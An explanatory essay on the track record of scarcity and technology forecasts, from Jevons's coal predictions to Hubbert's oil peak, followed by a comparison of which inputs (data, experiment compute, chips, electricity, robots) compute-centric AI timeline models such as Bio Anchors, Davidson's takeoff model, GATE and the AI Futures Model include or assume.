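A shortage raises the price of the scarce input, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use something else, or invent a method that needs less. Substitution also gets easier with time. A factory with coal-fired boilers has to burn coal this year, but over fifty years its owners can switch to another fuel.

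### Coal, metals and oil

The English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when coal powered most of British industry. Britain had mined 83.6 million tons in 1861, and Jevons put the growth rate at about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate Britain would mine 2,607 million tons in 1961, and about 100 billion tons over 110 years. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that only about 83 billion tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons expected deeper mines to make coal more expensive until growth stopped, rather than the coal running out. He also expected industry to move to countries with cheaper coal, above all the United States.

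Jevons rejected the alternatives to coal. He thought wind, water and tides were too weak or unreliable, and that petroleum was scarcer than coal. He also expected that better engines would not save coal, because cheaper steam power would lead people to use more of it.

Jevons was right that growth in coal output would stop. British output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913 and was about 190 million in 1961, a fourteenth of the extrapolated figure. But the decline had more to do with lost export markets than with exhausted mines, and most of the coal in Hull's estimate is still underground. The British economy kept growing because it found other fuels, though the switch took decades. The Royal Navy was changing over to oil before the First World War, yet coal still supplied about nine-tenths of Britain's energy in 1950, and oil overtook it only in the early 1970s.

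Prices fell much sooner in the best-known bet on scarcity. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet anyone who thought that a growing population would make raw materials scarcer. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of September 29, 1980. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

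High prices in the 1970s had encouraged companies to open mines and look for substitutes. Aluminium replaced tin in drinks cans, and glass fibre began to replace copper in telephone networks. Simon was also lucky that the bet started when prices were high, that a recession soon cut demand, and that an international tin cartel ran out of money to prop up the price in 1985.

The outcome of the bet depended heavily on its starting date. In 2010, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran it for ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than he lost. The investor Paul Kedrosky calculated that Simon would have won bets starting in eight of the ten years of the 1980s, but in only four of the ten years of the 1990s. New mines take years to open, so a shortage can last most of a decade, and the mines opened in response can then cause a glut. The bet shows that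 people can relieve a shortage within ten years, but a single decade is poor evidence of how often they do.

The third case is a forecast that held for almost half a century. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, assumed that oil production follows a bell-shaped curve, and that the area under the curve equals all the oil that companies will ever recover. He calculated that United States production would peak in about 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil would delay the peak by only five years because production was growing so fast. American output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to 5 million.

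Companies then increased the amount of oil they could recover by drilling sideways through shale and cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid, a method called hydraulic fracturing. Neither technique was new. Companies had fractured wells commercially since 1949, and Mitchell Energy spent most of the 1980s and 1990s learning to extract gas profitably from Texas shale. Oil producers adopted the combination in the 2000s, as prices rose to a peak of more than $100 a barrel in 2008. American output passed its 1970 record in 2018 and averaged about 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024.

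Hubbert's forecast for the world failed sooner. He expected production to peak in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but producers pumped about twice that much in 2000, and output was still rising. In the same paper that was right about American oil for decades, he also expected nuclear power to take over from oil, an optimism that was common at the time.

Hubbert's forecast for American oil production would have counted as a success in 2005 and a failure in 2020. It was still a good forecast for anyone planning a refinery in 1975, because a warning can be useful even if the problem is eventually solved, as long as the solution comes too late to affect the decision being made.

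### What happens when researchers check whole lists of forecasts

Famous cases cannot give a failure rate, because people remember them for how they turned out. Jevons and Ehrlich are well known partly because they make good stories about experts who underestimated human ingenuity. Warnings that prove correct attract less attention, and few people outside the chip industry remember Gelsinger's warning about heat. To estimate a rate, someone has to collect forecasts without regard to their outcome and then check all of them. Cold Takes, a blog that discusses the long-run future, reports that a wide search for systematic evidence on futurists found little.

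The most famous list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It contains 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. Based on their average ratings, about 45 percent of the forecasts counted as accurate. The figure was about 80 percent in computing and communication, and below about 50 percent in all other fields. The experts gave high ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

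Kahn and Wiener probably expected to do much better. Muehlhauser notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that they said they would agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one. Those odds imply a probability of up to 83 percent, so they must have thought the first hundred were even more likely.

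A lagging input explains only some of these misses. Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people did not want them. Kay also argues that a forecaster in 1966 who extended the pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. The forecaster would have expected too little only in electronics.

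Larger samples give similar results. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) coded nine attributes of each forecast and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. The study counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. By that standard, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14 percent of longer ones did.

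Carie Mullins, one of the paper's authors, also ran two larger studies. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first, for the US Department of Defense in 2012, extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. Numerical trends were again more accurate than opinion. The second, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, about population and the economy as well as technology. About 35 percent succeeded under the same 30 percent rule, compared with an estimated 21 percent for random guesses. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time and expert forecasts 16 percent. Unlike the earlier research, this study found no loss of accuracy beyond ten years.

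These results are encouraging for people who forecast by extending trends, including those who track a single input. A trend in one input can be quite informative even when the forecaster has no theory of the others. But a trend in the outcome itself, such as a city's population, already reflects every input that affected it in the past. The studies did not separate forecasts that extend such trends from forecasts that infer an outcome from one input.

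Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This doesn't show that excessive optimism and excessive pessimism are equally common, because researchers can calculate an error in years only for events that have happened. In Mullins's main statistical sample, that was possible for 236 of 423 forecasts. Some of the other 187 predicted that an existing condition would last. But the comparison of early and late errors also leaves out any forecast of an invention that still doesn't exist, even though that forecast was too optimistic.

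The same sample offers weak evidence that experts were too pessimistic. The 19 events they forecast that did happen came, on average, about six years earlier than predicted. But nearly all of these forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND survey, and some of its respondents seem to have predicted things that already existed.

### Why the rate is still unknown

The large retrospective studies don't record why each forecast failed, so they can't show how often forecasters overlook a lagging input. They also lack a sample of forecasts that something would *not* happen because of a particular limit, which they would need to measure the opposite error. Mullins's 2018 data contain no forecasts that an event will not occur before a given date, and the study's rules exclude causal forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen". The team checked only three forecasts from *The Limits to Growth*,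 the best-known scarcity book of the 1970s, and two of them succeeded.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 predictions, most of them for 2020, from works published between 1990 and 2000, and judged their overall accuracy quite high. Where the original said that a technology could arrive if some other line of research progressed, they rewrote it as a flat statement that the technology would arrive. This made scoring easier but removed the second input, which is the information that would help here. They also counted a technology as available once a system had passed its tests, whether or not any army had bought it, which excludes many of the delays that come after invention.

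Japan's government surveys come closest to recording causes. Since 1971 the country has asked experts about every five years which technologies will arrive over roughly the next thirty years. The experts answer twice, seeing a summary of everyone's answers in between (the Delphi method). Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports that around 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had come about at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) found about the same share among 1,596 topics, most of them from surveys in the 1990s. These shares are higher than Mullins's partly because they include partial or late successes.

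Yokoo's assessors attributed each failure to technical difficulty, social problems, cost, a rival technology or low need. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall and accounted for more than 75 percent of failures in medicine and health care. Cost mattered most in fields such as energy, transport and construction. In the 1987 and 1992 surveys, a rival technology was the reason for about 30 percent of failures. For instance, an international network for digital telephone lines became unnecessary once other networks could do the same job.

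None of these categories means "another necessary input did not keep pace". A driverless car that cannot yet handle roadworks would probably count as a technical difficulty, and so would a drug that does not work. An expensive reactor would go under cost, whether its builders had overlooked construction or misjudged it. We therefore cannot tell from the Japanese data how often single-driver errors occur. The data contain even less about limits that people overcame, because the survey questions are about what will arrive.

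Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked American predictions from those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two outlooks, but it is a rough one, because a bottleneck is only one of many reasons people might predict no change.

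The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that those who applied one big idea to every question generally did poorly, even when the idea was correct. His examples of such ideas include Moore's law and environmental doom. His findings are consistent with forecasters often missing a lagging input and also often mistaking a temporary limit for a lasting one, but how often they make either error is unknown.

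### Ceilings that come from a fitted curve

Some forecasters assume a limit without naming any input. They fit an S-curve to the data, meaning a curve on which a technology spreads slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y is the level of adoption, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate is r × (1 − y/K). When adoption is at 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1 percent below its initial level, and at 10 percent of the ceiling it is 10 percent below. Ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide or mimic such a small slowdown, so early data provide very little information about where the ceiling is.

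*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Oxford, finds that standard fitting methods tend to underestimate the ceiling on growth, and that the bias can persist even after 30 percent of the curve is visible. The remedy is to simulate growth with a known ceiling, measure how far the usual method falls short, and adjust the real estimate accordingly. For solar power and electric vehicles, the adjusted estimates point to sustained growth.

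This is the best systematic evidence that forecasters expect limits too soon, but it concerns a particular statistical method. Wagenvoort's second set of results, drawn from 120 historical growth curves, may also overstate how well technologies do, because the data had to contain complete S-curves. Inventions that stalled early or never found buyers could therefore be left out. A forecaster does not know whether a young technology will complete its S-curve or fail in one of these ways.

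The thesis does not forecast that every technology will outgrow expectations. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90 percent range of 13,000 to 470,000. That median is higher than nearly all the scenarios in the latest major report of the UN's climate panel. The median for wind is about 5,000 terawatt-hours, which is below many of the panel's targets.

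### One working route is enough

There is also a general argument for expecting people to get around limits. In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that critics often show that one way of building something will fail and conclude that nobody will ever build it, even though only one way has to work. People learned to fly without copying a bird's wing, and engineers replaced vacuum tubes, which could not keep shrinking, with transistors. Steady exponential growth may turn out to be a series of S-curves, with a new method taking over each time an old one levels off.

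If there are n independent routes, and each has probability p of working, then

Probability of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten independent routes to a technology each have a 10 percent chance of working, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one works. A critic who examined them one by one would be right to expect each to fail, but would probably be wrong to conclude that the technology will fail.

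The result changes if all the routes share a step. Let c be the probability that someone solves that step:

Probability of success = c × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With c at 20 percent, the ten routes together have a 13 percent chance, and adding more routes can't raise that above 20 percent. Gwern acknowledges that a law of physics can rule out every route at once, and that some technologies depend on a step with no apparent alternative. Gwern's example is iterated embryo selection, a proposed way to select for genetic traits over many generations in the laboratory. It requires scientists to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and probably only one procedure will work. Synthesising a genome from scratch doesn't depend on a single procedure, because there are many ways to join the chemical units of DNA.

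Whether a step is unavoidable often depends on how the forecaster describes the goal. Raising British coal output required British coal, but people who wanted heat and motion could get them from oil. Anyone building a 10 GHz processor had to deal with the heat, but they could also make computing faster by using several slower processors. Drug testing is harder to avoid, because however a company finds a drug candidate, it still needs evidence that the candidate works in people.

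The argument is weaker as a guide to dates. Gwern suggests extrapolating a trend by twenty years and calls that "a minor error of timing" in the grand scheme of things, but that delay could bankrupt a company that counted on an early solution. The examples also have a selection problem, since flight, the atomic bomb and the Moon landings all succeeded. Human hibernation had several conceivable routes too, but none worked in the 33 years that Kahn and Wiener allowed for it.

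## What do compute-centric AI timeline models assume about other inputs?

To date a certain kind of AI, a compute-centric model needs an estimate of how much computation it requires and a forecast of the supply. The early models considered only the speed of computers. Later ones use effective compute, with the physical part split into price and spending:

Effective compute in the largest training run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

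"Software" here means algorithmic efficiency. Modellers can let a shortage of another input, such as electricity, slow the growth of one of these terms. They have done this for several inputs since 2020, and some of the additions delayed the forecast date while others brought it forward.

### Hardware as fast as the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and forecast when computers would match it. Moravec worked up from the retina. He reckoned that a computer needs about a billion operations per second to do the retina's job, and that the brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion operations per second for the whole brain. The date then follows from the growth of computer speed:

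Date = current year + doubling time × log₂(brain speed / computer speed)

If an affordable computer is a thousandth as fast as the brain and computers double in speed every 18 months, they will catch up after ten doublings, or 15 years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed moves the date by only five years.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recounts three forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. In 1988 Moravec forecast AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil, writing in about 2000, expected it in the late 2020s.

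These dates are for the arrival of the hardware, and AI will arrive with it only if people have the right programs, and any data those programs need, by then. According to *GATE*, Moravec and Kurzweil expected large breakthroughs once computing power approached certain thresholds, so they were assuming that software would follow. Of all the timeline models, theirs comes closest to a pure single-driver forecast.

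### The cost of training

A computer as fast as a brain still has to be trained, so in 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train an AI system as well as to run it. Her draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* summarises the method. Cotra made six estimates of the training requirement with 2020 algorithms, each from a biological comparison:

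- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs during childhood.
- The evolution anchor is all the computation in the evolution of humans from the first organisms with neurons.
- Three neural-network anchors assume an AI model that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, with an allowance for less efficient algorithms. They differ in how long the model has to run to learn from one data point.
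- The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome, and a long run for each data point.

For the neural-network anchors, the calculation is roughly

Training compute = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra based the number of data points on experiments that measured how much data a model of a given size needs. If the model has to work for an hour instead of a second to learn from each data point, training takes 3,600 times as much computation. Needing more data raises the compute requirement, but the calculation includes no limit on how much data developers can get.

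Cotra's weighted combination of the anchors ranges from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations. To convert this range into dates, she forecast the price of computation, the progress of algorithms and the most anyone would spend on a training run. The median date was about 2052.

Cotra spent much less time on these three forecasts than on the anchors, and called them "much more tentative and unstable". The post objects that she still entered each as a single number, so her uncertainty about them didn't widen the range of dates. It also argues that her price forecast is too optimistic. She had the cost of computation halving every 2.5 years for fifty years, which makes it about a million times cheaper. One estimate for the preceding decade was a halving every 3.5 years, which over fifty years would make it only about 20,000 times cheaper. Cotra knew about the slowdown, but gave weight to the older,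 faster trend because it had lasted longer and had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware.

Extending a price trend also assumes that companies can keep paying for new chip factories. A commenter on the post who came from the chip industry noted that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080. Someone pointed out in reply that each new factory also produces far more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. The objection about factory costs matters mainly for forecasts that run past the middle of the century, as many of Cotra's simulated dates do.

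### Research split into tasks

In Cotra's model, AI systems do not speed up the development of their successors. Tom Davidson added this feedback in a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His Full Takeoff Model estimates when AI could "readily" perform all cognitive tasks, meaning that organisations could profitably put it to work within a year if they made this a priority.

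Davidson's best guess is that training such a system with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations, and that 10³² would be enough for AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He thinks the gap between the two could plausibly be anywhere from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold. As the largest training run grows from the lower figure to the higher one, AI takes over one task after another, and people move to the tasks that remain.

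If AI performs a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between these two values:

Minimum = 1/(1 − x)

Maximum = 1/(1 − x)³

Suppose that AI performs half the tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, with twice as much labour for each task, and output doubles if AI keeps up with them. With unlimited AI workers, output rises to only 8 times its original level, because the human tasks limit it. Once AI performs three-quarters of the tasks, output is 4 times its original level if AI keeps up and 64 times if AI workers are unlimited. In both examples, the higher figure is the lower one raised to the power of 3. This exponent reflects Davidson's guess about how well one task can substitute for another, and corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.67.

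*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model applies a CES function of this kind separately to ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function's inputs are capital, labour and effective compute. Some tasks require capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, the capital is the computers that run experiments, so in Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's, a shortage of compute for experiments can slow algorithmic progress.

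Davidson then estimates from historical data how research effort turns into progress. Each doubling of cumulative spending on AI software research has come with about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has come with about 5 doublings of operations per dollar. He calls his estimate of software spending "shaky".

The Open Philanthropy report gives a median arrival date of 2043 across 10,000 simulations with different parameters, with a 10 percent chance of arrival by about 2030 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, apparently from a different version. In the report's comparison, Cotra's framework gives 2053, even though Davidson used her distribution of training requirements. In his best-guess scenario, help from early AI systems brings the date forward by about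 six years, and faster growth in spending by about two. Davidson's more detailed model gave an earlier date because it included the labour of early AI systems, one of the things Cotra had left out.

Davidson lists data among the omissions. He writes that progress could be slower or faster depending on how quickly data and training environments expand. He also notes that high-quality data, unlike compute, was not already doubling every one to three years. As a rough allowance for this in his final estimates, he lengthened the transition from 20 to 100 percent of tasks by around 30 percent, to account for delays in putting AI to use and for work such as gathering data. But he also raised the probability of a transition of less than a year, in case AI improves in a sudden jump, and the median stayed at about three years.

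Davidson's model assumes that worldwide spending on computation doubles about every three years once investors recognise what AI is worth. He based this rate on the revenue of chip companies, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. A better chip design takes about a year to reach production. A reader objected that new factories may need new machines, whose makers may also have to build factories. Davidson agreed that the delay could be longer and explained that one year was an average over improvements that do and don't need a new factory. The model has no separate equation for energy and includes its cost only through the trend in operations per dollar.

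Critics have also pointed to the chip industry's dependence on Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. By one estimate, a Chinese invasion would set AI development back by about 20 months while another manufacturer caught up. That delay is small compared with the range of a forecast whose middle 80 percent of probability runs from 2030 to beyond 2100.

Davidson's draft report on takeoff speed ignores the time it takes to deploy a new technology. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer argues that growth can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, and that the report should either defend this assumption or model the delay. The reviewer also asks the report to state clearly and early that the model includes robots only as part of capital.

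But the reviewer also doubted that software and hardware gains simply multiply. In one comparison, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating that growth from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations gives an extra factor of about 150, which a fixed efficiency multiplier leaves out. The reviewer thought there was a good chance that AI would arrive much sooner than Davidson forecast, through new methods that the model cannot represent.

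### Research as a flow of money

The research group Epoch AI built GATE in 2025 to study how AI affects the economy and how economic growth pays for more AI. It uses a production function for research that is standard in growth economics:

Growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is algorithmic efficiency, I is spending on software research, and θ sets the overall scale. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as methods improve. If φ is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. The exponent λ measures how well extra money turns into extra research, so if λ is ½, spending has to quadruple to double the growth rate. A second equation of the same form covers hardware, and each growth rate falls to zero as its technology approaches a physical limit.

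Because I is a sum of money, the model doesn't distinguish researchers' salaries from the cost of their experiments. *GATE* calls this a simplification and suggests a lower λ for anyone who expects a shortage of researchers. The simplification works well if money can buy people, AI labour and experiments in sensible proportions, but the equation can't represent a company with plenty of AI researchers and too few chips for their experiments. In a review of the paper, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt complained that he could not find any split of compute between experiments and other uses, even though he believed more compute was going into research than into training or useful work.

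A second function converts effective compute into automation. Below a lower threshold, AI performs only the tasks it performs today. Above an upper threshold, T, it performs every task in the economy. In between, the automated share rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows tenfold. If AI starts with 10 percent of tasks and T is 10,000 times the lower threshold, AI performs 55 percent of tasks when effective compute is a hundredth of T. With the median parameters, full automation arrives in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

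GATE models chip supply in more detail than the others. It assumes that the faster investors expand the stock of chips, the more each additional chip costs, and that total costs rise faster than the square of the investment rate. The paper justifies this by citing the specialised equipment involved and the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to bring a chip factory into production. GATE also assumes that about 30 percent of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

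GATE accounts for electricity only through a very high cap on computation. It limits the world's computers to 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year so that their heat doesn't warm the planet too much. An H100, a leading AI chip when the paper came out, performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so reaching the cap would take more than six quadrillion of them. A shortage of power stations or grid connections would slow the growth of computing long before then.

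According to its paper, the GATE model "abstracts away from important non-compute inputs like data availability and quality". Greenblatt could not tell whether advanced AI in the model could speed up the building of chip factories, and he suspected that GATE in effect leaves out AI that is much faster or better than people. That would make its forecasts of the later stages too slow.

### Automating the programmers

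The AI Futures Model, released by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, uses METR's measurements of time horizons as its yardstick instead of the brain. It extrapolates the growth of time horizons and uses a guess at how long a horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers to estimate the effective compute at which AI would reach it. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that can do all of a leading AI company's coding.

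The model's equations for research are more detailed than GATE's:

Experiment throughput = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Growth rate of software efficiency = S^(−β) × research effort

C is experiment compute and L is human and AI coding labour, each adjusted for diminishing returns. α is the weight on compute, and β corresponds to φ in GATE. "Research taste" is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.87.

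Since σ is below 1, extra coding labour can speed up research only up to a ceiling. The authors' 90 percent range for that ceiling runs from a 2-fold to a 201-fold speed-up, so how much experiment compute matters remains very uncertain, even though the equations include it.

The group had published a simpler model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. With median parameters, that model predicted a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks the five years down:

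- Adding experiment compute as an input to research accounts for about one year. The old model had included only labour.
- Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff accounts for about another year.
- A smaller boost from partly automated research accounts for about two years. The old model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug.
- Changes to other parameters, mainly those that govern time horizons, account for about one year.

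About two of the five years therefore came from inputs that the earlier model had omitted or expected to grow too quickly. This is an unusually direct measurement of how far such an omission can shift a forecast date, though it compares two models, both of which could be wrong.

The December 2025 version still has no equation for data. According to the post, the model "implicitly assumes now that any data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress", though data could turn out to be more or less of a bottleneck than this. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, used his judgment to account for this. With his parameters, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible data bottlenecks. He did not say how much of the year and a half was due to each, but guessed that modelling data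 would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves.

His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo added one year for general caution, which took his median from 2029 to 2030. Kokotajlo saw data efficiency, or how much AI can learn from limited data, as one of two plausible weaknesses of current methods. But he was not sure AI had to overcome this weakness before it could greatly accelerate AI research. He also recalled that over the previous decade AI had overcome one supposed limit after another.

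Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction for the period after the Automated Coder. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, which he thought could make a substantial difference within a year despite their longer lead times. He raised the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43 to 60 percent, mainly for this reason and because researchers could switch to projects that need less compute.

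One assumption about the trend affects the forecast more than any of these adjustments. Kokotajlo's version assumes time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. When he replaced this with ordinary exponential growth and kept his other parameters, the projected arrival of the Automated Coder was five years later, in 2034.

Because time horizons are hard to interpret, the group added two other measures in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also extrapolate AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four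 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The uplift figure of 2 is uncertain. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI would help them were less willing to take part. A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic produced an average of 4. If uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, the same calculation would give a date about a year later.

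Coding uplift and revenue are closer to outcomes than to inputs, but extrapolating their trends still assumes that data and experiments will keep contributing as they have so far.

The August version also simulates the training run needed before a software improvement shows up in a new model. The earlier version left out this delay, and including it makes very fast progress less likely. After weighing all three methods, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

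### Which jobs the forecast covers

These dates refer to different achievements, and whether robots matter depends largely on the achievement. An Automated Coder works entirely on computers, so a shortage of robots could delay it only indirectly, for example by slowing the construction of data centres.

Davidson's target is broader. He counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. To meet the target, AI must be able to do the cognitive parts of a plumber's work, such as looking at the leak, choosing a repair and deciding from second to second how to move. The target excludes the purely physical part, which takes a body. AI could therefore meet it in a world with hardly any robots, where plumbers would still have jobs doing the physical work.

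Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines or equipment would raise total economic output only about 6-fold, much less than full automation suggests, while they could speed up hardware research about 100-fold. Physical capital therefore matters much more for forecasting cognitive AI's effect on the economy than for forecasting when it will arrive.

GATE's target includes the purely physical part of the plumber's job. Its automation function doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive work, and the paper lists this as one way the model could be more realistic. Once effective compute passes T, AI can perform every task in the economy, including laying pipes and caring for patients. The model's economy still needs ordinary capital, which takes time to build, but no task has to wait for someone to invent or manufacture a suitable robot. GATE's date of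 2034 for all work is nine years earlier than Davidson's median for cognitive work alone. Different parameters and newer data probably explain part of that gap, but the treatment of physical work makes such an early date possible.

Cotra's target is harder to classify because she defined it by its effects, which must match those of the Industrial Revolution. AI could hardly have such effects without changing factories, transport and buildings. But her calculation estimates the year when training such a system becomes affordable, and none of those changes have to happen before then.

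### What each model includes

In the table, "modelled" means the input has its own quantity or constraint. "Assumed to keep pace" means the calculation depends on the input but lets it grow along with something else. "Absent" means the calculation doesn't use the input.

| Model | Data | Experiment compute | Electricity and chips | Robots and physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and Kurzweil | Absent | Absent | Assumed to keep pace | Absent |
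| Cotra (2020) | Assumed to keep pace; raises the compute requirement | Absent | Assumed to keep pace, through a price trend | Absent |
| Davidson (2023) | Absent | Modelled | Chips modelled; electricity assumed to keep pace | Modelled only as part of capital |
| GATE (2025) | Absent | Assumed to keep pace with research spending | Chips modelled; electricity absent except for a heat limit | Assumed to keep pace with compute |
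| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Assumed to keep pace with algorithms | Modelled | Modelled together, as slower growth in compute | Absent; the Automated Coder needs none |

Several cells are judgment calls. Davidson's capital combines robots with all other machines, so it gives little information about robots in particular. The AI Futures Model takes its compute supply from a separate projection. The post lists chip production, energy, investment and recruitment as possible reasons for slower growth, but the forecast has a single line for compute instead of separate limits for power stations and chip factories. If the projection is wrong, the model cannot show which constraint was responsible.

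Data is the most consistent gap, since none of the five models includes a limit on its supply. Early models also left out experiment compute, but modellers added it within a few years as they became more interested in AI that does AI research.

### Why modellers still rely on compute

Modellers justify their emphasis on compute by its record of predicting AI progress. *GATE* argues that few factors "rival compute, duly adjusted for software improvements, in predictive power". The paper cites research on scaling laws, formulas that predict an AI model's performance from the resources used to train it, and studies in which models steadily got better at handling images and text with more training compute and better algorithms. It also quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation are the most effective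 in the long run.

Scaling laws are good evidence that compute matters, but weaker evidence that forecasters can ignore the other inputs, because they describe what happens when developers increase data along with model size.

Another argument for tracking only compute is that it is easier to measure. Researchers can count chips and estimate the operations in a training run, and they have records going back decades. Nobody has a comparable series for research taste or the quality of training data. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Each additional input needs its own growth rate and a value for how well other inputs can replace it. If a modeller has to guess both, including the input may not make the forecast more accurate.

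The review of Davidson's draft suggested testing whether the extra detail helps by starting the model in 2012 and seeing how well it predicts the following ten years. The reviewer recognised that this would be a lenient test, since Davidson had partly fitted the parameters to those years. Comparing a forecast published in advance with what happened is a stricter test, and the older models have been in print long enough to be checked this way.

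## How have compute-centric AI forecasts fared so far?

In her 2020 report, Cotra gave a median date of about 2052 for transformative AI, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the report, puts most current estimates for human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It is too early to judge Cotra's date itself, but she derived it from yearly growth rates, and there are now enough data to check each rate separately.

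### Biological anchors, input by input

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with figures from Epoch AI. Most of the results apply to Cotra's model too. Epoch's figures use both data from 2020 to 2025 and AI companies' plans for the next few years, so they are partly projections.

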